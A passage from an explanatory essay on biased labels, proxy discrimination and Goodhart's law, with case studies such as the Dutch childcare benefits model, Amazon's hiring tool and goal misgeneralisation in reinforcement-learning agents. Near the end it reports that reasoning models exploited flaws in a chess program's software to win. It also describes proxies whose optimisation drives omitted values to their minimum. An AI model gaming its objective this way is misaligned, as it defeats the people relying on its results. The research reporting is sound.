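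Another approach uses differences between decision makers to fill in what is missing. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the choice of decision maker as an instrument, a source of variation in who gets selected that is otherwise unrelated to the outcome, but describes the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong. In court, according to *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, such an instrument requires that judges be randomly assigned and affect defendants' later behaviour only through the decision being studied. A judge who also imposes curfews could break the latter condition. A strict judge must also detain everyone whom a more lenient judge would detain, which could fail if the judge is strict about drugs but relaxed about theft.

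De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the experts saw. These corrections can fail for lack of overlap, as when staff on a child protection hotline never send an investigator for a certain kind of call, which leaves no outcomes to reweight. The researchers propose filling some of these gaps with cases on which experts consistently agree, although experts can agree and be wrong. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested such a method in simulations that varied the bias experts shared. The method performed best in every setting except the one the paper calls its failure mode.

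These methods are still developing. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes newer evaluation techniques by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who demonstrated them in criminal justice. But if an organisation has one loan officer and no record of what he asked, no formula will recover the answer.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Selective labels leave blanks that analysts can count. Under-recording is harder to notice because an event that nobody saw looks the same in the data as one that never happened.

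The COMPAS risk score counts a new arrest as reoffending, but an offence leads to an arrest only if someone notices it, the police respond and an officer decides to arrest. Vehicle searches have the same problem, since police find what is in a car only if they search it. *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* therefore uses separate variables for whether police searched a driver and whether they recorded a crime.

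Suppose two districts have 10,000 residents each, and 10% of residents in each district commit an offence in a given year. Police detect half the offenders in District A and a quarter of those in District B.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share detected | 50% | 25% |
| Offenders on record | 500 | 250 |
| Recorded offence rate | 5% | 2.5% |
| Offenders among residents with a clean record | 5.3% | 7.7% |

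People in Districts A and B offend at the same rate, but a system that knows only where people live and predicts each district's recorded rate perfectly will give residents of District A twice the risk score of those in District B. A landlord who turns away anyone with a score above 4% would refuse everyone in District A and nobody in District B. A clean record is also weaker evidence of innocence in District B, because a larger share of offenders there have no record.

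The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate. A twofold gap in the record could therefore come from twice as much offending, twice as much detection or a mix of the two, and arrest data alone can't show which. With an outside estimate of the detection rate, the true rate can be found by dividing the recorded rate by it. For example, recorded rates of 5% and 2.5%, with detection rates of 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, both give a true rate of 10%. The estimate has to be recent, because detection changes when police send patrols to places where past records show more crime. Dividing by the detection rate also doesn't correct for mistaken arrests.

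### The Dutch childcare benefits case

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits office, Toeslagen, used a risk classification model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefit staff should check by hand. The office built the model when the public was worried about the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

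A junior finance minister described the model in a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, at first mostly ones that the office had already checked by hand. They later added applications that the model had selected and some that the office had chosen at random. Each month the model gave every pending application a score from 0 to 1, and staff checked as many of the highest-scoring ones as they had time for. They could not see the score or the reason for the selection.

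For childcare benefit, the indicators included income, benefit debts, having a partner, the number and age of the children, the type of care and the distance between home and the childcare provider. Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, although accounts of the case sometimes claim that it penalised dual nationals. It also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office included to find out how long someone had been in the country. In a second letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) acknowledged that this indicator could be linked to nationality.

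The office's own procedures affected which applications counted as incorrect. If applicants didn't send the documents it asked for, or if the office failed to file them properly, it could wrongly cut the benefit. A later official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined a sample of 600 childcare applications that the model had selected. Staff had written to 448 of the applicants for information. Of the 221 who did not reply fully, only 71 received a reminder. The model could therefore learn from applications that were labelled "incorrect" because a letter was lost or unanswered.

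Selection could delay a new applicant's payment by up to several months. Until the end of 2019, the office also applied the law so strictly that staff could stop and reclaim the benefit because a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. About 79,000 people went through these manual checks between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them. The junior minister attributed part of this to demography, because people on low incomes receive the highest benefits, but wrote that he could not rule out bias.

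*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, but did not find enough evidence to call the practice racial discrimination. The regulator later fined the finance minister. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 criticised the model because it lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias, and concluded that its use led to unequal treatment and stigma. According to the inquiry, officials also confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

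The model was one part of a wider scandal in which officials wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. The inquiry's chairman, van Nispen (2024), presented its findings and quoted a mother who had received a demand for €125,000. The model selected more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom are officially recognised victims of the scandal.

Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the nearly 93,000 applications the model selected. This apparently high success rate can't show how many applicants had really made a mistake, because the decisions came from the same strict rules and missing letters as the training examples. The 2024 study found no sign that staff treated these applicants more harshly than people selected in other ways. However, it did not assess whether the model had selected the right people, and its comparison group for rent benefit turned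 out to be unsuitable.

The nationality indicator lost predictive value over the years, and the office dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018. The tax authority attributed the decline to better public information and an improved application form. An unrepresentative first set of examples would have produced the same decline, as the model gradually received more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The office kept no documentation of training before March 2016, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

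### Checks to make before training

Comparing police records with a victim survey gives an estimate of how much crime the police miss. The survey asks people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. The estimate is usually a range. If the estimated detection rate in District B is between 20% and 30%, the true offence rate there is between 8.3% and 12.5%. Victim surveys miss offences without an obvious victim, such as drug possession, and they can miss people with no fixed address, who may also be missing from official records.

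Random inspections are better where they are possible, because nobody's suspicion determines who is in the sample. If 10% of all benefit applications contain a mistake, checking 400 at random will usually give an estimate between 7% and 13%. But a group that makes up 5% of applicants would have only about 20 files in that sample. Inspectors would expect to find two mistakes among them, but could easily find none or four, so they need to sample small groups more heavily. Random selection also doesn't change what inspectors count as a mistake. A Dutch official who treated a mislaid document as a mistake would have done so in a random sample too. Some random checks are also costly or unacceptable, because a bank would have to lend to people it expects to default, and a court would have to release people it considers dangerous.

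A perfectly accurate record can still be a poor guide. Suresh and Guttag use the term historical bias for cases where accurate data reflect conditions that people don't want a system to perpetuate, such as those that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods. Surveys and inspections can't detect this bias because the data contain no errors.

To find who is missing from the record, analysts can count how many people in each group were eligible, applied, were selected and have a recorded outcome. In the loan example, these counts would show that 400 of 1,000 applicants have no repayment history, but not how many of them would have repaid. Analysts also need an outside source, such as a census, to include people who never applied because they expected a refusal, and they can't compare groups whose membership nobody recorded.

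Interviewing the people who made the records can reveal problems that the data alone would not suggest. A loan officer can explain what he asked about that the form had no room for, and a benefits clerk can explain what she entered when a document was missing. But interviews can't measure how common those problems were, and people may misjudge what influenced them, as the judges who responded to noise presumably did.

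Interviewees sometimes give wrong answers. In July 2017 the Dutch tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select childcare benefit applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this statement had been incorrect or incomplete. The regulator obtained the model's scorecards, which listed nationality among the indicators. Interviewers should ask for such documents as well.

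## Finding the inputs that stand in for group membership

Removing nationality from the Dutch childcare model could not guarantee equal treatment by nationality, because the age of a person's citizen service number is linked to nationality. Analysts who delete a column for race or sex have the same problem, often with far more inputs that could stand in for the deleted column.

Sometimes a combination of inputs reveals group membership when no single input does. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give an example from a German dataset of loan applicants. No woman in it is both single and borrowing to buy a car, so those two facts together identify an applicant as a man. In their example, a model rates an applicant called Yahya as a good credit risk, and five facts about him guarantee that rating: his age, savings, marital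 status, the length of his last loan and the purpose of the new one. Sex is not among them, but no woman in the data could have had all five. Sonna and Grastien also prove that when such a combination exists, two decision rules can agree about every real applicant even though only one of them mentions sex. Checking whether a rule mentions sex is therefore a poor test of whether it depends on sex.

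Weak clues can also add up to reveal an applicant's sex, even when none of them looks like a record of it. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and each of ten words is 1.5 times as common in women's CVs as in men's. A CV with one of these words has a 60% chance of being a woman's. If the words occur independently within each sex, a CV with all ten has a 98% chance, because the odds are 1.5 to the power of ten, or about 58 to 1.

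### Testing whether a stand-in is available

The basic test is to train a separate model to predict the deleted group label from the remaining inputs. Analysts test it on people held back from training and report its accuracy as an AUC, which is 0.5 if the model is only guessing and 1 if it separates the groups completely. The test requires knowing the group of at least a sample of people. A flexible model is better, because a simple one can miss combinations like the single car buyers. A low score is only weak reassurance, because a better model might find what this one missed.

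A high score shows that a stand-in is available to the system, but not that the system uses it. In the training example, the shift code identifies part-time staff, so the AUC for contract type would be 1 whether the employer trained the system to predict hours or actual benefit. But the code helps predict hours and not benefit, so only the system trained on hours would use it to pass over part-time staff.

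### Testing whether the system uses it

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, propose a definition that separates these cases. A model has what they call proxy use if some step in its calculation meets two conditions:

- **Association:** the result of the step is closely associated with group membership.
- **Influence:** changing the result of the step can change the model's output.

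They illustrate it with a bank that uses zip codes. Suppose there are four zip codes with equal numbers of applicants. Everyone in W1 and W2 is white, everyone in B1 and B2 is Black, and half the applicants in each are keen to borrow and the rest are lukewarm. The table compares three rules the bank might use.

| Whom the bank approves | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Association of the zip-code step with race | Influence of the step |
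|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone from W1 and W2 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone from W1 and B1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keen applicants from W1 and W2, lukewarm ones from B1 and B2 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

Influence here is the chance that the decision changes when the step's result is replaced with that of another applicant chosen at random. All three rules depend on zip codes to the same degree. The rule in the middle row doesn't sort people by race, while the rule in the last row sorts them completely and refuses every Black applicant who really wants a loan. Comparing approval rates would not reveal the problem. An analyst has to look inside the model to tell these two rules apart.

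Datta and colleagues measure association with a formula from information theory:

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

*X* is the result of the step and *Z* is the group. *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Z* is known, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the total uncertainty about both. The formula measures how well *X* and *Z* predict each other. In this example, a full zip code reveals race, but knowing race leaves two possible zip codes, which is one bit of uncertainty out of a total of two, so the full zip code scores 0.5. If the formula measured only how well an input predicts race, any input detailed enough to reveal race would count as a perfect proxy, however the model used it. Datta and colleagues point out that with enough inputs one can expect to predict any protected group, so a ban on such inputs would rule out most trained models.

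Datta and colleagues tried the method on a standard dataset of about 48,000 people, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as an approved loan. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree's first question was about relationship status, and the possible answers included "husband" and "wife". Their repair procedure replaces parts of a model with constants until no unacceptable step is above the chosen limits. Here it kept the relationship question and removed a question about education further down, which reduced the influence of relationship status. They say the ideal repair would have been to remove the gendered answers from the relationship field.

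The definition doesn't distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, and Datta and colleagues leave that judgement to people. In a Japanese credit dataset, a question about joblessness had a stronger association with gender than the model's final decisions did, but a lender could argue that it needs to know whether a borrower has a job. An employer might use gaps in employment to judge recent experience, although these can also stand in for disability.

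The method also requires full access to the model, and someone who wants to hide proxy use can write the model so that no single step shows it. Even when no one is trying to hide it, many weak clues scattered through a model may together have a large effect while each stays below the limits. This is a serious gap for systems that process text, where thousands of words might each carry a little information about sex.

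### A biased score and 1,112 applications

When the input is text, analysts can change it and see how the output changes. Social scientists have long tested employers this way by sending applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, applied the idea to 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and most scores were between 10 and 17.

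The researchers treated these scores as correct, then deliberately biased them by adding a random amount averaging *b* points to each man's score and subtracting a random amount with the same average from each woman's. They converted the CVs, essays, letters and transcripts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. They added some structured data, left out gender and trained a model to predict the biased scores from about 1,000 numbers per applicant.

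The model's bias is measured as the average score of male versions of the applications minus the average score of female versions. Language models generated both versions of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles, family terms and references to organisations such as sororities.

The effect of the biased labels follows from a short calculation. If *p* is the probability that an applicant is male, judging from the inputs, the best prediction of the biased score is

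predicted score = predicted true score + *b* × *p* − *b* × (1 − *p*)

The last two terms add up to *b* × (2*p* − 1). Replacing a female version with a male one therefore changes the prediction by

bias = baseline + 2*b* × shift

The baseline is the change in the predicted true score, and the shift is the average change in *p*. Isley and colleagues estimated a baseline of −0.67 and a shift of 0.912. The bias in favour of men is then −0.67 + 2*b* × 0.912, which is about 1.15 points when *b* = 1 and about 3.9 points when *b* = 2.5. The bias they measured in the trained models matched the formula almost perfectly.

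If the inputs contained no information about gender, the shift would be zero and the biased labels would add no bias of this kind. But a model could predict applicants' gender from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. As *b* rose, the share of women among the top 20% of applicants fell steeply to practically zero at *b* = 2.5. The average true score of the selected group also fell, because less qualified men replaced better qualified women.

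The test can also miss bias. When *b* is about 0.37, the two terms in the formula cancel, so an analyst who swapped names and pronouns would find no bias on average, even though the model had learned from biased scores.

### Four ways to take gender out

One remedy, called orthogonalisation, is to transform the embeddings until they are independent of gender. Isley and colleagues analysed it but did not test it. If it works completely, each sex's expected share of the places equals its share of the applicants, whatever their qualifications. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are women, but women make up 120 of the 200 best. A selection of 200 would then include 100 women on average, 20 fewer than if the best 200 were chosen, even though the technique is meant to protect women.

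Redaction removes gender clues from the text before the model sees it, for instance by replacing "she" with "they". This makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so redaction always passes the swapping test. But a model could still predict gender from the embeddings of the redacted text with an AUC of 81.2%, so a model trained on biased scores could still track gender. Passing the swapping test is therefore weak evidence that redaction has removed gender information.

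Another option is to score both versions of every application and average the two scores. Averaging also passes the test automatically and generally did better than redaction, but it removes the baseline along with the effect of the biased labels. The baseline favoured women because the embeddings had missed information that was relevant to the scores and correlated with gender, so removing it penalised women unfairly. Compared with the best method, the averaged models selected substantially fewer women and a much less academically prepared class.

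The best method started with the qualities that matter. The researchers worked with admissions staff to draw up 396 measures: 14 for essays, 8 for work history, 39 for letters of recommendation and 335 for academic record. Language models filled in the measures for each application, a narrower task than screening the applicants, and the researchers trained a model on the results. The method had almost no measured bias at any value of *b*, and it selected the most gender-balanced classes with the highest true scores.

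Isley and colleagues admit that drawing up the measures takes time and expertise, and that biased labels can still distort each measure's weight. If women do more public service, for example, scores biased against women will make public service look less valuable than it is. They also admit that the measures leave out group membership where it might be useful, as in some medical predictions or in a policy meant to make up for past exclusion.

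The comparison probably makes the 396 measures look somewhat better than they are. The "true" scores came from admissions officers at the same programme whose staff helped to choose the measures, so the measures were likely to predict those scores well. The artificial bias was also simple, since it depended only on gender. Real evaluators might undervalue women only in quantitative subjects, and a model could learn that pattern through the measures for those subjects. The study gives good reason to choose inputs by their relevance, but it covers only one programme and one kind of bias.

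### When an extra input makes predictions worse

The researchers also trained a model on both the measures and the embeddings. It predicted the biased scores more accurately than the model trained on the measures alone, but the true scores less accurately. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had already worked out when to expect this. Their comparison of two cost models for the care programme showed a similar effect.

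Their main example is arrests. In the two districts from the previous section, police detect half of all offences in District A and a quarter in District B. Suppose one resident of each district has two arrests from last year. Going by the detection rates, the person in A committed about four offences and the person in B about eight. Suppose also that behaviour only partly persists, so each person's offences next year will be two plus half of last year's number.

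| | Resident of A | Resident of B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 4 | 6 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2 | 1.5 |

A model given only the number of past arrests assigns both people the same risk. If it is also given the district, it correctly predicts more arrests for the person in A. But a court that uses that prediction to judge who will offend will rate the person in A as more likely to offend, when that person is actually less likely to.

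Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that analysts should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the other way round. The simple form of the result assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the input. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, this conflict doesn't arise, and extra inputs generally help.

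Analysts can check only half of the condition from their data, because they can see how the district relates to arrests but not to offences that nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed why this matters with data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Since they had no record of true offending, they simulated it under different assumptions about the effect of neighbourhood. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of offending when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than similar people arrested elsewhere. When they assumed a strong enough effect in the opposite direction, predictions were better with the neighbourhood included.

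One suggestion is to collect the true outcome for a small sample of people or, if that is impossible, to try a range of plausible assumptions. Neither approach tests whether an input reveals someone's group. An input can improve or worsen predictions of the true outcome whether or not it reveals group membership, such as race or sex.

### Stand-ins learned from correct labels

The baseline of −0.67 in the admissions study came from a model trained on the scores before anyone had biased them. That model scored the female version of an application two-thirds of a point higher than the male version, although the researchers treated its training labels as correct.

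This can happen when a relevant input is missing. Suppose that public service adds five points to an applicant's score on a 100-point scale, and that 60% of women and 20% of men have done public service. If the inputs don't cover public service but do reveal gender, the best available prediction adds three points for every woman and one for every man. A woman who has done no public service gets three points she hasn't earned, and a man who has done public service gets one point instead of five. The labels are accurate, but the model uses gender in place of the missing input. Once the model has an input for public service, gender no longer improves its predictions.

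Isley and colleagues found the same pattern. When they added the 396 measures of academic performance, which the embeddings had captured poorly, the bias in favour of women almost disappeared. Deleting more inputs would have been the wrong fix, because the model lacked inputs it needed.

They suggest this might also explain Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which is usually cited as a case of biased labels. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms in CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.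 It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral to the terms they had found, but they couldn't be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

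The usual explanation is that the tool copied the existing workforce. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a system that looks for CVs like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the same demographics. The other explanation is that the tool lacked information about some of the qualities that made people good at the job, and used gendered words as a substitute. This would have counted against women only if those qualities were more common among the male applicants.

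Some of Dastin's details are consistent with missing information. The models learned to give little weight to common technical skills such as programming languages, they often recommended unqualified people, and their results were almost random by the end. This suggests that the inputs contained little that predicted good performance. However, poor data could have had the same effect, and the report doesn't specify what outcome the models learned to predict. Missing information and biased past decisions could also both have contributed. An engineer could have tried to separate them by adding better information about applicants' skills. The penalty for "women's" should then shrink if it came from missing information, and largely remain if it came from biased past decisions. Nobody has published such a test, so confident accounts in either direction go beyond the evidence. Neutralising the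 word "women's" would not have been enough in either case, because the models could still have used the verbs as a stand-in for gender.

### Correct rewards and wrong goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a similar failure in reinforcement learning, where a software agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

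They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct, just as the labels were correct in the public service example, but in every level the agent had seen, "go right" had worked as well as "get the coin". In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

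More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were.

However, a few exceptions are not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games in which they could control how often the intended goal and the easy substitute required different behaviour. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With standard training, agents in two games kept pursuing the substitute until the two goals differed in about 10% of training levels. In the third game, 1% was enough.

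Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 levels out of 1,000, and each piece is worth one point. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 990 of the 1,000 possible points. Standard training maximises the average score, and learning about the exceptions would raise that average by at most one percentage point.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with training based on regret, the gap between what an agent earned in a level and the most it could have. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of zero in 990 levels and one in the other ten. A regret-based method picks out those ten and trains on them more often. In the cheese game, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels separated the goals. The most advanced version, which used the exact value of the highest possible reward, worked in all three games even when such levels were as rare as one in 100,000.

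That version is more advanced than the methods available in practice, because designers rarely know the highest possible reward. When the researchers estimated it from the agent's past results instead, one regret-based method did worse than standard training in a game about collecting keys and opening chests. Most of the methods also need some exceptions to start from. If the cheese is in the corner in every level, a method that can only replay or slightly alter existing levels won't find any exceptions.

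The lesson applies only in part to the employer. If every early finisher in the data is part-time, training on those data cannot separate the shift code from the contract. The employer can look for exceptions, such as the full-time warehouse team that moved to the early shift, and give them more weight in training. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the exceptional cases, and the employer's label is not. If the label is hours of training, giving the exceptions more weight would correct the scores of full-time early finishers. Part-time staff would still have few hours on record, so training would still favour using another input that identifies them.

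## Deciding how hard to optimise a proxy

Better labels and inputs bring a proxy closer to its goal, but some gap usually remains, so the people responsible have to decide how much optimisation pressure to apply. An employer who uses a flawed test to turn away the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants applies little pressure, while one who uses it to hire only the top scorer out of 10,000 applies a great deal.

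### When half of a gain is real

Call the measure *M* and the goal *G*, so that

*M* = *G* + error

For a hiring test, *M* is an applicant's score, *G* is their ability, and the error comes from luck and the choice of questions. Suppose ability and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 points. Because ability and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of the points an applicant scores above the mean. Applicants who score 20 points above the mean are on average 10 points above it in ability, and those who score 40 points above are on average 20 points above, so half of any gain in *M* is, on average, a gain in *G*.

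When *G* and the error have different spreads, the share of a gain that is real is Var(*G*) / [Var(*G*) + Var(error)], where Var is the variance, or squared standard deviation. If *G* had a standard deviation of 10 points and the error had one of 5, the share would be 80%.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls cases like this benign. As the cut-off rises, the correlation between score and ability among the successful applicants shrinks towards zero, but their average ability keeps rising.

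However, the average ability of those selected can rise while one group is increasingly excluded. Suppose the test marks group B down by 5 points relative to group A, which is equally able, and 10,000 people from each group apply. A cut-off 20 points above group A's average admits about 790 people from group A and 390 from group B. A cut-off 40 points above it admits about 23 and 7. The stricter cut-off selects abler people, but group A's selection rate rises from about twice group B's to about three times.

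### When more selection stops helping

Now suppose the test is fair to both groups, but one applicant in 1,000 has bought the answers and scores 100 points too high. These applicants are neither more nor less able than the rest.

| Cut-off above average | Average ability of those selected, no cheating | Average ability, one cheat in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| 30 points | 17.5 | 16.6 |
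| 40 points | 22.1 | 15.5 |
| 60 points | 31.5 | 0.4 |

At a cut-off of 20 points, cheating hardly matters because so many honest applicants pass. At 60 points, almost everyone who passes has cheated, so the employer does no better than by choosing at random.

An error distribution has a heavy tail if extreme errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. The effect in the table can then continue however high the cut-off goes, because there are always larger errors to find. The outcome depends on how the error's tail compares with the goal's. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) says that selecting on the proxy remains useful while the goal has the heavier tail, but that further selection becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's.

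*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several cases mathematically. In two of them, the goal's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the proxy's error is exponentially distributed, selecting more strictly on the proxy improves the average goal value up to a point and then has no effect. If the error follows a heavier-tailed power law, the average rises, then falls back to what random choice would give. In another case, the error's tail is heaviest where the goal is worst, and the average can fall without limit.

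El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. Selection can be counterproductive when the share of candidates selected is smaller than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation between the measure and the goal among all candidates. The limit is about half of all candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. The care programme automatically identified the top 3% of patients, which would require a correlation above 0.999 to stay within the limit. But the limit is far too strict in some cases. When the goal also had a heavy tail in one example, the limit was one candidate in 256, but harm began only at about one in four million.

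Tail weight is also an unreliable guide when the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal, and a lighter-tailed error makes the goal fall faster.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful, because that would require a formula for the goal. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, since its errors can grow in any direction its objective does not constrain. They argue that this is likely but do not measure the errors. An employer with a narrower task can instead test its cut-off score by giving some top scorers and some middling scorers a day's trial work. If the top scorers do no better, the cut-off is too high.

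### Four ways for a measure to fail

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish. The regressional variant arises from the ordinary gap between a measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. This variant is the easiest to handle, because a coach who knows how loosely height and skill are related can give height less weight to match.

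In the extremal variant, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values of the proxy. Some of the tallest people in the world owe their height to a hormone disorder that damages their joints, so a coach who searched the whole world for the tallest people might find some who can barely run. The coach could not predict this from data on ordinary players.

The causal variant arises when a measure and a goal are correlated but changing the measure doesn't affect the goal. Staff who take many courses tend to be keen to learn, but putting a reluctant employee on six courses increases his training hours without making him any keener. An employer can test whether courses make staff keener by assigning some at random.

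In the adversarial variant, someone manipulates the measure, as the applicants who bought the answers did. AI systems can do this too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do so, but Maier and colleagues (2025) cite research in which reasoning models told to beat a chess program often exploited flaws in the game's software once they seemed unable to win legally.

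### How under-weighting becomes exclusion

None of these variants describes who loses when a measure fails. Suppose a council has 100 hours of home help a week to divide between two equally large groups of residents. If the first group gets *x* hours and the second gets *y*, the true benefit is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra hour helps a group less than the one before. The council's software estimates benefit from a survey that records only a fraction *w* of the second group's benefit. It therefore maximises

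√*x* + *w*√*y*, with *x* + *y* = 100

At the best split, the last hour given to each group must add the same amount to the objective, so 1/(2√*x*) = *w*/(2√*y*), which gives *y* = *w*²*x*.

| Weight *w* | Hours for first group | Hours for second group | Second group's true benefit | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.9 | 55.2 | 44.8 | 6.69 | 14.12 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
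| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With a weight of 0.5, the second group loses 37% of its benefit, but the total falls by only 5% because the first group's gain offsets most of that loss.

Diminishing returns protect the second group here, because its first few hours are so valuable that even a low weight secures some of them. If every hour helped as much as the last, the true benefit would be *x* + *y*, and the software would maximise *x* + *wy*. With any weight below 1, even 0.99, the first group would then get all 100 hours. The true total would be 100 however the council divided the hours, so a council that monitored only the total couldn't detect that half its residents were getting nothing.

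The training example works in this second way. A part-time employee's benefit appeared as a quarter as many hours as a full-time employee's, which is a weight of 0.25. Each additional place was worth as much as the one before.

### Leaving something out altogether

A weight of zero omits the second group from the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied such omissions in a general model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so they can't have more of everything. Each attribute has a lower limit. The objective is fixed and covers only some of the attributes, and the system maximises it.

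The paper's first theorem shows that if a system settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lower limit. If one were still above that limit, the system could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

This need not be a disaster if the lower limit is tolerable. In the council example, the limit is zero hours, so the total can't fall below 10. The second theorem applies when, roughly, people won't accept endless gains in some attributes as compensation for endless losses in others. Full optimisation then leaves people below any given level of welfare if the lower limit of an omitted attribute is low enough.

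Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the platform maximises only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two rise to 7.07 each, the others fall to zero, and the total is 14.14.

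Adding the missing attributes can still leave a proxy unsafe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that proxies can also cover every attribute but in too simple a way, and gives a condition under which such a proxy can still be catastrophic. The paper also describes an agent that controls two railway switches with four possible settings. The agent values three settings exactly as people do, but gives the top value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. It would pass a test that allows one mistake in four, but would choose the crash if it optimised strongly enough. The paper's theorem proves only that such an agent can exist, and doesn't estimate how often training would produce one.

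### Too capable for a simple objective

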